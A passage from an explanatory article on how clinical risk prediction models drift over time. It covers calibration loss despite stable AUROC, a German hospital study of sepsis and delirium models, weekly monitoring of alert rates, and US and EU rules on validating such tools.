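| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |

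The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the model went from predicting 1.4 times too many deaths to 2.7 times too many.

Both kinds of shift seem to have occurred. The formula stayed the same, so its average prediction must have risen because the patients' recorded features changed. The patients were older, for example, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. That change alone should have made deaths more common, but they fell by about a third, so patients with the same record must have had a lower risk than before. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare are likely reasons.

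Kidney-injury models developed on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 maintained an AUROC of roughly 0.75 until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined how models performed over time at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. The researchers, some of whom work for the software company Dedalus, trained separate models at each hospital for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, then tested them on patients from later years, up to 2021. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years, but at the community hospital the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks. The specialist centre's sepsis model showed a slight shift, and the kidney-injury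 models showed none.

This is weaker evidence of drift than the EuroSCORE figures. The researchers judged the shift from the shape of the curves, and neither the average nor the largest gap between predicted and observed risk clearly grew over the years. They suggest that the labels may be the cause. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which depend on coding policy, while the kidney-injury labels came from standard criteria based on laboratory values.

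At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of stays involved sepsis in both years and the AUROC remained about 0.96. Even if the model caught every case, only about 14% of flagged stays involved sepsis in 2018 and about 10% in 2021. The researchers think the increase in alerts probably came from longer patient records with more observations. At the specialist centre, the sepsis alert rate hardly changed.

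The researchers found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the models remained as useful as before. That conclusion depends on the alert threshold. The sepsis model raised an alert at a predicted risk of 2.67%, which assumes that 36 false alarms are acceptable for each true alert. At that ratio, the roughly five extra alerts per 100 patients reduce net benefit only as much as missing one sepsis case in eleven would. Nurses who have to respond to every alert might weigh false alarms differently.

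A hospital can track the alert rate, the average predicted risk and the share of missing values every week, because none of these requires knowing patients' outcomes. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to compare predicted with observed cases. If the example hospital's model predicts 200 cases in a year and only 160 occur, chance is an unlikely explanation. At a hospital where the model predicts 46 cases and 37 occur, the shortfall is proportionally the same but could easily be due to chance.

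### What the law requires

In the United States, a federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required suppliers of health software to give hospitals information about their decision-support tools, including how they had validated the tools and tried to reduce bias. The rule covered predictive tools that are not regulated as medical devices, according to MedTech Dive. A hospital could use this information to judge whether a model's development patients resembled its own, but the rule did not require the hospital to test the model locally. Also in January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled medical devices should submit before selling them.

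The European Union's AI Act deals with transfer more directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to use training and test data that are sufficiently representative and reflect the geographical and functional setting where the system will operate. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it and, where they control the input data, to ensure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.
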